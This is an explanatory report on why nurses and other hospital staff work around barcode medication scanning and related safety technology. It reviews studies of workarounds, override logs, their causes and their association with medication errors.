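# Why frontline staff bypass safety technology: barcode scanning, drug alerts and AI safeguards

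## How barcode checking works and what counts as a workaround

Hospitals use technology to keep patients from getting the wrong drug or dose. Bedside scanners compare a drug with the doctor's order, prescribing software warns of dangerous combinations, locked cabinets release only approved drugs, and infusion pumps flag doses outside set limits. Nurses, doctors and pharmacists rely on these systems every day but also regularly bypass them. People who use AI tools at work or drive partly automated cars now bypass safeguards too, but the hospital cases are older and better documented.

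Barcode medication administration (BCMA) is the best studied of the hospital systems. A nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug, and software checks both against the order. This is the last chance to catch a mistake before the drug enters the body. The Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit that rates American hospitals on safety, reports in its *Factsheet* (2026) that over 30% of the errors behind preventable drug injuries happen at this step. *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings* (Mahmoud, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 37 million administration errors a year in hospitals in England, of which 7.5% are moderate or severe in terms of harm.

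### One dose, given as designed

The nurse first scans a personal badge (Baysari, Lehnbom and Westbrook, 2013, *Bar code medication administration systems*), which links the steps that follow to a named person. Next the nurse collects the drug. In American hospitals it usually comes in a single-dose packet, often from a computerized cabinet on the ward, while in British hospitals it more often comes from an ordinary box in the ward's medication room. The nurse then checks the label against the order on the screen and goes to the bedside.

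The nurse asks the patient for a name and date of birth and checks the answer against the wristband. The nurse then scans the drug and the wristband, and the software searches the patient's record for an order that fits the drug. If it finds none, it shows a warning. Otherwise, the nurse gives the drug, and the system records the dose in the electronic medication administration record, which lists what the patient has received and when. The nurse repeats these steps for each patient.

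The order of the steps can vary, but according to *Mindful Workarounds in Bar Code Medication Administration* (Lichtner and Dowding, 2022), the nurse needs to work with one patient at a time and finish every check before that patient takes the drug. A nurse who checks several patients' drugs together can still mix them up on the way to the beds.

*A Novel Use of Bar Code Medication Administration Data* used scan times to measure the nine o'clock medication round at one large Veterans Affairs hospital in 2014–15. It estimated that a registered nurse with four patients, each due six drugs, would need about 70 minutes. American guidelines allow most drugs to be given up to an hour early or late, which makes a two-hour window. On one ward, where licensed practical nurses (who have less training than registered nurses) typically had ten patients each, the median round took 127 minutes, longer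 than that window.

### What the software compares

The procedure aims to ensure what nurses call the "five rights": the right patient, drug, dose, route (such as by mouth or into a vein) and time. The list varies slightly. *Closed-loop medicines management* (Khan-Patel, 2025), a presentation for NHS England, includes the drug's form instead of the time.

A completed scan does not confirm all five. Lichtner and Dowding describe a chain of matches, only some of which the software makes. It matches the wristband to a record, and the drug's barcode to an order in that record, including the dose, route and time. It cannot check that the wristband is on the right person, which depends on the nurse asking. The scanner also reads only the package and cannot detect how the drug is then given, so a drug ordered for injection into a muscle will pass even if the nurse injects it into a vein.

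A scanner's beep can mislead users because it means that the scanner has read the code, not that the drug is correct. In 2026 the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American patient-safety organization, surveyed hospitals on its new recommendations and received 93 responses. ECRI's *Survey Shows Room for Improvement with Three New Best Practices for Hospitals* lists among the reported problems that users do not always realize what the sound means.

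The largest gap in barcode checking is that it doesn't catch errors in the order itself. Suppose a doctor enters a prescription for a blood-pressure drug in the wrong patient's record. The wristband matches the record, the drug matches the order, and the nurse gives the dose after doing every step properly. Only a nurse who knows the patient and thinks the order looks odd could still catch the mistake. Lichtner and Dowding worry that nurses will question orders less once a machine appears to have approved them. The evidence on that is thin, and some of it points the other way. Baysari and colleagues describe a study in which nurses spoke their thoughts aloud as they worked, and most nurses' thinking did not change after scanning was introduced.

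Scanning can also reveal incorrect orders. After Helsinki University Hospital introduced it as part of a new record system, staff reported more ordering errors. *Implementing a New Electronic Health Record System in a University Hospital* suggests this may be because nurses could previously give a medicine regardless of what the original order said, whereas the new process depended on the order being correct.

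### Slips, workarounds, overrides and sabotage

A slip is an error in which someone means to do the right thing but does something else, as when a nurse reaches for one box and picks up the one next to it. The scanner is there to catch slips.

A workaround is a deliberate way of getting work done. *Work coordination, workflow, and workarounds in a medical context* (Kobayashi, Fussell and colleagues, 2005), an observation and interview study at a major teaching hospital, defines workarounds as "informal temporary practices for handling exceptions to normal workflow". *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2013), a review of 58 studies, defines them as behavior that may differ from what the organization prescribes or intends, and that gets around a real or perceived obstacle to reach a goal or reach it more easily. "Temporary" may not always fit,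 though, because Debono and colleagues also found senior staff passing workarounds on to junior staff, and whole groups adopting them as normal behavior.

An override is deliberate as well, but the system provides it. The nurse dismisses a warning, or gives a drug without a scan and picks a reason from a list, and the software records the choice. Hospitals need overrides because a patient in cardiac arrest cannot wait while a nurse deals with a torn barcode. But a nurse can also use an override meant for emergencies to get through an ordinary busy morning, and the override then becomes part of a workaround.

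Sabotage differs from all of these because its purpose is to do harm or to defeat the system for its own sake. Debono and colleagues excluded intentionally malicious violations from their review.

An observer cannot always tell which of these has happened. A nurse who gives a drug without checking the patient's identification band may have forgotten the check or may have skipped it to save time. Debono and colleagues counted this as a workaround where a study suggested that the time needed for the check was the obstacle.

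Lichtner and Dowding also distinguish workarounds that cancel the safety check from those that keep it. A nurse who picks the patient's name from an on-screen list instead of scanning the wristband cancels part of the check, because nothing then confirms that the open record belongs to the person in the bed. By contrast, if a wristband is off the patient's wrist, a nurse who confirms with the patient that its details are right and then scans it breaks the rule but still completes every match.

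This distinction comes from reasoning about how the system works. Lichtner and Dowding did not count how often each kind occurs or how many errors follow. The distinction is still a better guide to danger than compliance alone, because a nurse who follows every step can give a drug that a doctor ordered for another patient.

### Does scanning prevent errors?

The best-known evidence comes from Poon, Keohane and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration*. The researchers compared units at an American academic medical center before and after those units began using scanning together with an electronic administration record. Observers watched nurses give 14,041 doses, and two clinicians then judged which errors could have harmed a patient.

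| Outcome | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Doses with an error other than timing | 11.5% | 6.8% |
| Doses with a potentially harmful error other than timing | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Errors in copying out orders | 6.1% | 0% |

Errors of timing fell too, by 27.3%, but the potentially harmful ones among them did not change significantly.

These effects are large, but they reflect the electronic record and the scanner together. The drop in copying errors to zero presumably came entirely from the electronic record, which removed the need to copy orders by hand, and it is unclear from the study how much of the remaining improvement came from the scanner. The study took place at one institution, without random assignment, and measured the potential for harm rather than actual injuries. With the system running, about one dose in fifteen still had an error unrelated to timing.

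Later reviews support the general finding, with caveats. *Scanning medication administration systems* (Raban, Gates and Westbrook, 2021), written for the Australian government's safety commission, covers 11 studies of administration errors. Most reported a reduction of some kind, but eight had no control group, none was a randomized trial, and most of the hospitals had introduced an electronic record at the same time. In one American study, errors other than timing fell by 54% on one ward, while the error rate on a second ward in the same building did not change significantly. The researchers attributed the difference to how nurses on the two wards gave out drugs.

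Mahmoud and colleagues, who summarize four systematic reviews, similarly conclude that scanning may reduce wrong-patient, wrong-drug, wrong-dose and wrong-route errors, that it has little effect on timing, and that its results vary widely.

In a simulation, Baysari and colleagues report that 39% of nurses gave a drug to the wrong patient when they worked by hand, compared with 8% when they used scanning. The nurses did the manual version first, so practice may explain part of the gap, but it seems unlikely to explain most of it.

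Scanning probably prevents a substantial share of errors when nurses use it as intended, but they don't always do so. In the studies that Raban and colleagues reviewed, adherence to scanning ranged from 55% to 95% or higher.

### How widely hospitals use it

Bar code medication administration (BCMA) began in the hospitals of the US Veterans Health Administration more than two decades ago, and 98% of American hospitals now have it, according to *A Novel Use of Bar Code Medication Administration Data*. In an earlier survey, 97.8% of responding hospitals had scanning on at least one unit, but only 30% fully met Leapfrog's standard for using it, Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Leapfrog: Hospitals aren't using medication safety technology effectively*.

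The share of graded hospitals that met the Leapfrog Group's barcode scanning standard rose from 47% in 2018 to 93% in 2025, according to the group's *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* (2026). The current standard requires hospitals to scan both the patient and the drug for 95% of bedside doses in units that have the system, and to take measures against workarounds.

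England is well behind, and nobody seems to have published a clear count. The health minister Zubir Ahmed told Parliament in *NHS: Software* (2025) that 81 hospital trusts and other NHS bodies of that type put patients' NHS numbers on wristbands as barcodes. Scanning needs a code like this, but having one on a wristband does not mean that staff scan it before giving a drug. Mahmoud and colleagues studied three trusts that had installed BCMA and found that its use varied widely from ward to ward.

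The way medicines are supplied makes scanning harder. American hospitals mostly receive drugs in single-dose packets, while British nurses also handle multi-dose boxes and medicines that patients bring from home, whose barcodes may differ from those on hospital stock. Some packages have no usable code. GS1 UK's *New survey reveals impact of missing and inaccurate medicine barcode data* reports that almost two-thirds of the 44 British healthcare organizations surveyed in spring 2026 had received medicines without barcodes in the previous month. GS1 UK is a barcode standards body and has an interest in the subject.

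### Counting workarounds

Researchers find out what nurses do with the scanner mainly by analyzing the system's logs or by following nurses and watching them work.

Scan logs are easy to collect and can be very large. The Veterans Affairs study covered 1,373,596 recorded doses from a single hospital in one year, each with a scan time and most with a bed location. A hospital can use such data to calculate the scanning rate for any ward or nurse, which is the share of doses or wristbands that the system records as scanned.

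A log doesn't record where the barcode was, so scanning a spare copy of a wristband at the medication cart produces the same entry as scanning the wristband on the patient's arm. Some hospitals that responded to the 2026 survey told ECRI that scans made after the patient had taken the drug were hard to detect, and that they had no way to stop nurses from scanning "proxy" barcodes, meaning substitutes for the code on the actual product or patient. The reasons nurses enter for an override are also unreliable, because nurses often pick the first one on the list, such as a broken scanner, which hides the real barcode faults.

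Researchers can also overestimate how many errors scanning catches if they count every logged warning as a caught error. Baysari and colleagues cite data from six hospitals in which 42% of attempted doses set off an alert. Nurses overrode 78% of those alerts, and only 10% of the overridden alerts reflected a real difference between the drug and the order.

An observer at the bedside can see spare wristbands and late scans, but observation is slow. Mahmoud and colleagues expected to see about 25 doses on an eight o'clock round and planned for 3,600 across nine wards. Nurses also know they are being watched, and in that study they had volunteered, so they may have behaved better than usual. An observer who sees a harmful mistake coming also has to step in. Observation does not reveal motives, which is one reason 37 of the 58 studies in Debono and colleagues' review combined methods, most often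 observation with interviews.

Mahmoud and colleagues designed their study to combine the alert log with observation. Researchers match each alert to what the observer saw at that moment, and a panel then decides whether a potential error triggered the alert or the alert was spurious.

To sort out why staff work around scanning, many researchers use a scheme called SEIPS (the Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety), which treats care as the product of a whole working system and groups the influences on it under tasks, technology, organization, environment and people. A nurse may skip scanning a dose for one or more reasons: the barcode is smudged (technology), six other doses are due (tasks), the computer cart doesn't fit beside the bed (environment), the hospital has no one who fixes bad labels (organization), or the patient is asleep or the nurse is new to the ward (people).

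## Five American hospitals: fifteen workarounds and thirty-one causes

The Veterans Health Administration required all its hospitals to have barcode medication administration (BCMA) running by 2000. *Improving Patient Safety by Identifying Side Effects from Introducing Bar Coding* (Patterson, Cook and Render, 2002) was the first study to describe the scanners' side effects. Patterson followed seven nurses at one hospital for 21 hours before the system came in, then 26 nurses at three hospitals for 60 hours afterwards.

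The three researchers identified five side effects, including confusion among nurses when the software automatically removed some overdue drugs from the screen. Doctors stopped looking at the medication record because it took too long to open. Nurses worried more about giving drugs on time because they had to type an explanation for every late dose. Unusual orders also took more work. One pharmacist spent 17 minutes splitting a gradually decreasing dose into 14 separate orders, a job that a pharmacist estimated had previously taken less than a minute.

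Nurses also skipped steps when they were busy. The software let them type in a patient's identification number instead of scanning the wristband, and all of them did this for at least one patient. They believed typing seven digits was quicker than wheeling a large cart into the room. Most tried not to disturb sleeping patients, and several said patients interrupted them with requests while they were checking the drugs. Some nurses scanned a wristband lying on a table next to the patient or stapled into the paper record.

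### How the researchers found the workarounds

*Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) provided the first systematic list of such practices and their causes. The work began as separate projects at a 470-bed academic hospital in the Midwest and a group of four East Coast hospitals with a total of 929 beds. The researchers compared notes, realized they had been observing the same thing, and pooled their material from 2003 to 2006. They also added interviews with managers and pharmacists at one more East Coast hospital.

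The researchers used five methods because any one alone would have missed something. They watched nurses give drugs, in 62 structured observations and by shadowing 31 nurses. They interviewed 29 nurses as well as pharmacists and managers. Two of them sat in on staff meetings about the system. At the Midwestern hospital, a team of nurses, pharmacists, doctors and engineers carried out a failure mode and effects analysis, in which people map the steps of a process and list how each could go wrong, why, and with what result. The team found 202 possible failures, 92 of them related to scanning. The researchers also examined a month of override records from the four East Coast hospitals.

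*Evaluation of Nurse Interaction With Bar Code Medication Administration Technology* (Carayon, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2007) describes the 62 observations from the Midwestern hospital in more detail. An engineer and a pharmacist watched the nurses together. In the 59 observations with a usable record of the steps, nurses followed 18 different sequences. They kept to the recommended order in 23 observations, and in another 21 they recorded the drug as given before the patient had taken it. In 21 of the 62 observations (34%), a nurse gave at least one drug without scanning it, often because the drug had no barcode or the hospital's database did not include the code.

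Koppel and colleagues counted a practice as a workaround only if someone had seen, reported or documented it, and they checked hospital policy to confirm that the practice departed from it. They identified 15 types.

### The fifteen workarounds

In seven of the fifteen workarounds, staff skipped a step. Some gave a drug without scanning it, or without scanning the patient. Some nurses relied on the alarm to catch mistakes and no longer read the label. Hospitals often require a second nurse to confirm a high-risk drug, and sometimes that nurse confirmed it without looking. Some doctors didn't check the electronic record to see which drugs a patient was already getting.

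In one workaround, nurses do the steps in the wrong order, usually by recording a dose before the patient has taken it. The software encourages this by prompting for the record straight after the scan, when the nurse may still need to crush tablets or assemble an infusion. If the patient then refuses the drug, the record shows a dose they never had.

The remaining seven are steps that no procedure allows:

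- scanning a copy of the patient's barcode that is somewhere other than on the patient
- preparing and carrying several patients' drugs at once
- scanning a drug's label after taking it off the drug
- scanning one package several times to stand for several packages
- taking the scanner into the room and leaving the cart, with its warnings, outside
- giving part of a dose and recording all of it
- muting the alarm

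### The thirty-one causes

Koppel and colleagues sorted the causes under the five SEIPS headings. Eleven causes concern the technology, three the task, twelve the organization, two the patient and three the physical environment.

Many of the technology causes are mundane. Batteries died, wireless connections dropped, and some scanners beeped for almost everything, so nurses ignored the beep for a wrong scan or confused it with other beeps. Some batteries wore out faster because staff who had been left with dead ones before charged them continually. One hospital group eventually replaced the batteries in all its machines. The technology causes also include too much trust in the technology.

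The task-related causes include emergencies and the fact that scanning was often slower than the alternative. The organizational causes are the largest group, and many are outside the nurse's control, such as a pharmacy sending a 10 mg tablet for a 20 mg order, a drug not entered in the hospital's list, poor training, and too few staff. In some cases, a label reminding nurses to scan covered the barcode.

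Patients could be agitated, in the shower or under sterile drapes. Insulin is an example of an environmental cause. A nurse had to carry the vial from the refrigerator to the scanner and back before going to the patient.

The researchers then drew up a grid showing which causes could lead to which workarounds. They linked technology and organizational causes to all fifteen workarounds, task causes to fourteen, and patient and environmental causes to seven each. Giving a drug without scanning it had 19 possible causes, so a hospital that fixes one, such as bad batteries, still leaves many others. The grid records the researchers' judgments about which causes are possible, so the number of links does not measure how much each cause contributes.

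### Duplicate wristbands

Koppel and colleagues found copies of patients' barcodes on carts, doorjambs, clipboards, supply-room walls and the scanners themselves. Nurses also carried copies in their pockets, on belt rings, or on their sleeves like bangles.

A workaround may begin when a patient has chewed or soaked their wristband, or when the nurse does not want to wake the patient. Carayon and colleagues describe one that began when a handheld scanner froze while a nurse was scanning a patient in an isolation room. A nursing assistant fetched a new wristband and a second scanner and did the scan in the hallway. This got the nurse past a real obstacle, but a spare wristband is also convenient when the equipment is working.

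Suppose a nurse in the corridor scans a drug and a copy of the patient's wristband, and the software confirms that the drug matches the order. The nurse then walks into a room and gives the drug to whoever is in the bed. If it is the wrong room, or if the patient has moved, the software can't detect the error, because both scans are already done.

Even a short gap between the scan and the dose can lead to a drug being given to the wrong patient. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Medication Errors Occurring with the Use of Bar-Code Administration Technology* (2008), a collection of error reports from hospitals in the state, describes a nurse who correctly scanned an antibiotic and the patient's wristband, then put the drug down to answer a call bell. About five minutes later, the nurse took it into the wrong room and gave it to another patient.

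The log counts a scan of a duplicate barcode as compliance because every copy carries the same patient number, but a nurse who reports a torn wristband and overrides the check lowers the scanning rate. If managers judge wards by their scanning rates, a ward with copies on the doorjambs may therefore look better than one where nurses report every broken wristband.

To prevent this, newer guidance recommends that hospitals limit and monitor the reprinting of wristbands, according to InpharmD's *What are best practices for medication barcode scanning?* It also recommends that they find out whether their software can accept only the code on the wristband and reject codes on labels and paperwork. That restriction would require the wristband's code to differ from the others. It would not stop anyone from scanning a second genuine wristband, which is presumably why the guidance also covers reprinting.

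### One package scanned several times

A dose often comes in several packages. If a patient needs 200 mg and the pharmacy stocks 50 mg tablets, the nurse should scan all four packets. Some nurses thought the pharmacy should have supplied the exact dose, or one packet may have a torn barcode. In either case, the nurse can scan one good packet four times.

If a nurse scans one 50 mg packet four times, the software adds up the scans and confirms a 200 mg dose, although the other packets haven't been checked. If one of them holds a different strength, or a different drug in similar packaging, the patient gets the wrong dose or the wrong drug, and the record still shows four correct tablets.

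Pennsylvania hospitals reported a similar case. A nurse took the wrong number of methadone tablets from a drug cabinet, scanned one of them and typed in the prescribed dose. The record then matched the order, although the nurse had given a different amount. Scanning each tablet would have shown the discrepancy.

### A cart that does not fit through the door

The East Coast hospitals mounted their computers on wheeled carts with 17-inch screens. Some carts were too big for the patients' rooms, and others had to stay plugged into an outlet in the corridor. Nurses scanned the drugs at the cart, then carried them and the scanner into the room to scan the patient's wristband.

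Here the nurse scans the right objects in the right order, and the wristband is on the patient's wrist. The software correctly displays a warning if the drug is meant for someone else, but the screen is in the corridor and the nurse is at the bedside. An audible alarm might help, unless the ward is noisy or someone has muted the alarm to let patients sleep.

In one of the Pennsylvania reports, a nurse prepared drugs for one patient, walked into another patient's room, scanned that patient's wristband and gave the drugs without checking the screen, which showed that this was the wrong patient. The patient received three incorrect drugs. The report does not include the screen's location, so the cart may not have been the cause, but Koppel and colleagues had predicted this failure.

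### One month of overrides

The override log covers December 2005 at the four East Coast hospitals. Staff recorded 307,698 doses that month. For 31,772 of them (10.3%), or about 1,025 a day, they overrode the drug check and gave a reason that the researchers could classify. Staff also identified patients 142,203 times and overrode the identity check 6,035 times (4.2%).

The shares below are the counts for each reason divided by those totals. They add up to more than 100% because some overrides fall under more than one reason. For example, a medicine a patient brought from home can count as both an unusual procedure and a missing barcode.

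| Recorded reason | Drug overrides | Share | Patient overrides | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan failed, cause not stated | 24,620 | 77.5% | 318 | 5.3% |
| Drug barcode missing or unreadable | 5,062 | 15.9% | – | – |
| Wristband missing or unreadable | – | – | 3,631 | 60.2% |
| Equipment failure, such as a dead battery | 575 | 1.8% | 1,334 | 22.1% |
| Unusual procedure, such as a patient's own medicines | 1,385 | 4.4% | 8 | 0.1% |
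| Partial dose or different form of the drug | 1,098 | 3.5% | – | – |
| Procedure did not fit, such as a patient in isolation or off the ward | 259 | 0.8% | 703 | 11.6% |
| Place where scanning did not work | 13 | under 0.1% | 373 | 6.2% |
| Patient asleep, agitated or otherwise occupied | 29 | 0.1% | 98 | 1.6% |

Three in five patient overrides involved a bad or missing wristband, and about one in five involved broken equipment, both of which a hospital could act on.

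The drug overrides are much less informative. In more than three-quarters of them, the user reported only that the barcode would not scan. The fault could have been in the barcode, the scanner or the software, and each would need a different repair.

Some of those barcodes may also have been fine and the drug wrong. American Pharmacists Association's *ISMP identifies persistent medication safety concerns for systematic elimination* warns that practitioners often blame the barcode when the scan failed because they have the wrong drug, time or patient. AHRQ PSNet's *Patient death tied to lack of proper escalation process* (2023) summarizes a case in which someone had swapped a bowel-preparation product and a dialysis fluid. The barcode system did not recognize the product, and the patient died. The American Pharmacists Association describes what appears to be the same case, in which the nurse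 misread the meaning of the failed scan and the pharmacy responded by sending a label without a product attached. Nobody knows how many of the 24,620 unexplained failures were warnings of this kind.

Some reasons are suspiciously rare in the override records. Patterson and colleagues found that most nurses tried not to disturb sleeping patients, yet sleep, agitation, showers and similar reasons together account for only 98 patient overrides. Koppel and colleagues connected slow or difficult scanning with fourteen of the fifteen workarounds, but it is the recorded reason for only 12 patient overrides and 35 drug overrides. Nurses may not want to record that they were in a hurry, and they don't need to record a reason at all if they can scan a duplicate wristband instead.

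Duplicates might also explain why staff in these hospitals overrode the patient check less often than the drug check, when other evidence shows the opposite pattern. Patterson and colleagues saw nurses skip scanning wristbands more often than drugs. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory cites a study of 85 hospitals in one American chain, where staff scanned 86% of drug labels but only 64% of wristbands in June 2004. The hospitals used different systems and counted different things, so the explanation is only a guess. Still, 4.2% is best read as a minimum for how often staff got around the patient check.

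In the year from June 2006, the log also recorded 23,828 alerts at the same four hospitals, about 2,000 a month, that warned of a mismatched drug or patient and after which the user apparently changed course. Some of these may have been trivial, but the system was stopping mistakes in hospitals where staff were also working around it.

### How far the findings reach

The sample is small. Four of the five main hospitals belonged to one group, and the log covers a single month. The study looked at two commercial systems, which together had about 30% of the market outside government hospitals.

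The systems were also new. The East Coast hospitals installed theirs between June 2004 and June 2005, so in December 2005 some staff may have had only about six months of practice. Some of the overrides could have been early problems that later faded. Carayon and colleagues note that the Food and Drug Administration required barcodes on most drug packages from 2006, so the share of overrides caused by missing barcodes may well have fallen since.

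Other weaknesses probably led the researchers to undercount workarounds. Nurses knew someone was watching them. The researchers would not have counted a workaround that a hospital had adopted as official practice. They also thought the hospitals they studied were better equipped than most, and expected other hospitals to have further problems.

The 2008 study's biggest limitation is that Koppel and colleagues did not count errors. They used the five rights and the failure analysis to work out which errors each workaround could cause. The Pennsylvania reports confirm that several of these errors happen, but not how often, because nobody files a report when a nurse takes a shortcut and the patient gets the right drug. The study is therefore strong evidence about what people do and why, but weak evidence about how dangerous it is. Researchers in Dutch hospitals later measured the link between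 workarounds and errors directly.

### Which causes have lasted

*Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies* (Kuitunen, Laakkonen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 11 qualitative studies from six countries. All of them reported barriers to scanning, and eight reported workarounds. The barriers included familiar problems such as damaged wristbands, drugs without codes, dead batteries, lost connections and carts that could not enter isolation rooms. The review is not fully independent confirmation of these problems, because the 11 studies include those by Koppel and Carayon. Its search also ended in November 2022.

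A newer system in Finland provides better evidence of persistence. Helsinki's university hospital introduced scanning in its children's department in 2020. In January 2023, some of the same researchers held three group discussions with 14 pharmacists who worked there. *Facilitators and barriers in using barcode technology to ensure safe medication dispensing* (Laakkonen, Kvarnström and colleagues, 2026) reports the findings.

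Barcodes were still the main problem. Many glass ampoules had no barcode, and the cardboard boxes that did sometimes had to stay in the refrigerator. Staff cut the barcodes out of empty boxes, kept them in the medicine room and scanned them when they prepared a drug. As with a wristband on a doorjamb, the scan shows only that the right barcode is in the room, not which ampoule the nurse is holding. Staff also scanned one ampoule when they had used several, a practice Koppel and colleagues had described fifteen years earlier. Other packages had several barcodes, only some of which worked, and staff without time to try each one skipped the scan.

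Hospitals can print the missing barcodes themselves, but this can introduce new errors. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory cites 128 labeling errors that hospitals reported to a national program in the summer of 2006. In 65 of them, someone had attached one product's barcode to a different product, and the scanner approves such a package every time. *15 hospital best practices for medication safety*, published by Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) now wants hospitals to test barcodes before a failure at the bedside gives staff a reason to work around the scanner.

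Equipment problems have also persisted. The Helsinki pharmacists complained of weak scanner batteries, faulty label printers and slow logins. Some colleagues still did not scan sleeping patients, in case the light or beep woke them. In its consultations with hospitals, ISMP has found shortages of wireless handheld scanners, which delay doses. A British nurse's account, published by the charity Patient Safety Learning, describes wireless dead spots where staff override the scanner and so get no warning of a wrong drug or patient.

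Nurses' unease about monitoring has also persisted. Patterson and colleagues met nurses who worried that managers would use the new data to compare their punctuality. More than twenty years later, Kuitunen and colleagues list comparing individual nurses and wards among the barriers to scanning, along with guilt at failing to complete the procedure. Such comparisons seem especially unfair when a nurse couldn't scan because the barcode was missing.

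Some things have improved. The Helsinki pharmacists said that more barcodes worked than before, that scanners were available and easy to move between workstations, and that the link with the drug cabinets worked well for tablets. Doctors had learned to write more complete orders. The pharmacists still found scanning slower overall than the old methods, although it saved time where it replaced a check by a second person, and they thought the added safety was worth it. Their view may be more positive than average because they were experienced users and not nurses on a busy medication round.

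Nobody seems to have repeated the 2005 log analysis at the same hospitals, so it is harder to say how much any single cause has eased. The clearest improvements are in things a hospital or its supplier can change directly, such as scanners, software and order forms. Drug packaging depends on manufacturers and regulators, and a sleeping patient or an emergency will interfere with any system that requires a bedside scan.

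## Dutch and Norwegian wards: workload, hospital policy and medication errors

Koppel and colleagues worked out which errors each workaround could lead to, but they did not count errors. In the Netherlands, van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2017) published a plan to count them, *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration*.

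Eight Dutch hospitals had bedside scanning when the researchers planned the study, and four of them took part. These four had used their systems for two to eight years, so the problems of a new system cannot explain much of what follows. Three pharmacy students, who had first passed an exam on observation methods, followed nurses on their medication rounds between 2014 and 2016. They used a method called disguised observation, in which the nurses knew that someone was watching but not what the students were recording, because the students said they were monitoring the medication supply system.

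After each round, the students compared their notes with the doctors' orders and the ward's procedures. A departure from the procedures counted as a workaround. The errors were mainly departures from the doctors' orders, such as a missed dose, a wrong dose or a drug that nobody had prescribed. The researchers left out mistakes in preparing drugs, since scanning can't prevent those.

In *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues (2020) report that 272 nurses gave 5,793 doses to 1,230 patients and used at least one workaround in 3,633 of those doses (62.7%). That is nearly eight times the 8% the researchers had assumed when deciding how many doses to observe. An earlier paper on the same doses, *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration*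 by van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2018), gives 66% in its abstract, but the counts support the lower figure.

In 1,307 of the 3,633 doses (36%), the nurse departed from the basic procedure, for example by scanning nothing. In 1,017 (28%), the nurse did not scan the patient properly, often because the patient wasn't wearing a wristband. In another 400 (11%), the nurse scanned the drug too early, scanned drugs for several patients at once, or ignored an alert. The rest presumably belong to the study's other categories, which include interruptions and broken equipment.

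The four hospitals had different rules, so the same act could be a workaround in one and correct practice in another. When a patient needed several tablets of one drug, one hospital required nurses to scan every tablet, while two told them to scan one and type in the number. If a patient was asleep or away, one hospital told nurses to leave the drug at the bedside, record it as given and check at two in the morning, so a nurse could follow the rules and still record a dose the patient had not taken. The 62.7% therefore depends partly on how strict each hospital's procedures were.

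### Three times the odds of an error

Van der Veen and colleagues found that the odds of a medication error were 3.06 times as high when a nurse used a workaround as when the nurse did not. The 95% confidence interval, a range of values that fit the data reasonably well, is 2.49 to 3.78, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

The figure of 3.06 is a ratio of odds, so it doesn't mean that errors were 3.06 times as common. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If 5% of doses without a workaround went wrong, for example, the odds of an error would be 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 3.06 gives odds of about 0.161 for doses with a workaround. Dividing 0.161 by 1.161 (one plus the odds) converts this to a probability. About 14% of doses with a workaround would go wrong, which is 2.8 times the rate without one.

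The gap between the odds ratio and the ratio of probabilities widens as errors become more common:

| Error rate without a workaround (assumed) | Error rate with a workaround | Times as common |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.9% | 2.9 |
| 5% | 13.9% | 2.8 |
| 20% | 43.3% | 2.2 |

The starting rates are assumptions, but they have some basis in a pilot at four other Dutch hospitals that partly used scanning. The researchers found error rates of 2%, 4%, 5% and 20% there. Those figures cover doses with and without workarounds and include badly timed doses, so they are only a rough guide.

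### Patients per nurse and the evening round

In the 2020 paper, the number of patients per registered nurse had the largest effect on how likely workarounds were. Nurses used a workaround for 2,221 of 2,626 doses (85%) when there were six or more patients per nurse, and for 1,412 of 3,167 (45%) when there were five or fewer. Time of day also mattered, with nurses using a workaround for 54% of doses in the morning round and 94% between six and ten in the evening.

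The table gives odds ratios adjusted for the other factors the researchers measured. If an interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no effect.

| Factor | Compared with | Odds ratio for a workaround | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six or more patients per nurse | Five or fewer | 5.61 | 2.90–10.83 |
| Round from 6 to 10 p.m. | Round from 6 to 10 a.m. | 3.60 | 2.11–6.14 |
| Round from 2 to 6 p.m. | Round from 6 to 10 a.m. | 1.60 | 1.05–2.45 |
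| Drug from a rarely used class | Digestive and metabolic drugs | 1.49 | 1.05–2.11 |
| Drug not taken by mouth | Drug taken by mouth | 1.28 | 1.05–1.57 |
| Under 99% of drugs barcoded | 99% or more | 1.22 | 0.47–3.15 |
| Nurse with two or more years' experience | Less than two years | 1.03 | 0.60–1.76 |
| Three or more drugs for the patient | One drug | 0.96 | 0.66–1.41 |

Part of the explanation is probably that nurses with too many patients skip steps that take time, but the staffing result is less solid than it looks from the odds ratio of 5.61. The four hospitals averaged 4, 5, 6 and 7 patients per nurse, so comparing five or fewer patients with six or more largely means comparing two hospitals with the other two. Each hospital had its own software and rules, and the analysis adjusted for differences between wards and nurses but not directly for the hospital. Some of the apparent effect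 of staffing may therefore come from other differences between the hospitals.

The results by day of the week are harder still to interpret. Workarounds were more likely on Mondays, Wednesdays and Saturdays than on Sundays. Van der Veen and colleagues attribute this to those days being busier, but Saturday is not an obviously busy day, and the other three weekdays did not differ significantly from Sunday. The published daily counts also add up to 110 doses fewer than the study's total.

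Experience made no detectable difference, which suggests a hospital would gain little by aiming its training only at new nurses. But the study only compared nurses with less than two years' experience with everyone else, so it could have missed a difference between, say, nurses with three years and nurses with twenty.

The result for barcoded drugs is only weak evidence against Koppel and colleagues' finding that missing barcodes matter. The split at 99% separated the one teaching hospital from the three general hospitals, so this was again a comparison of hospitals. The confidence interval runs from about half the odds to three times the odds, so the study can't rule out a large effect. Dutch hospitals also put their own barcodes on many drugs that arrive without them, which left little variation to study.

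The researchers suggest practical reasons why nurses may not scan drugs that aren't taken by mouth. Nurses often leave patients to use their own ointments and inhalers, and may forget to scan these drugs. With an infusion, the vial of powder may have a barcode while the bag the nurse mixes it into has none.

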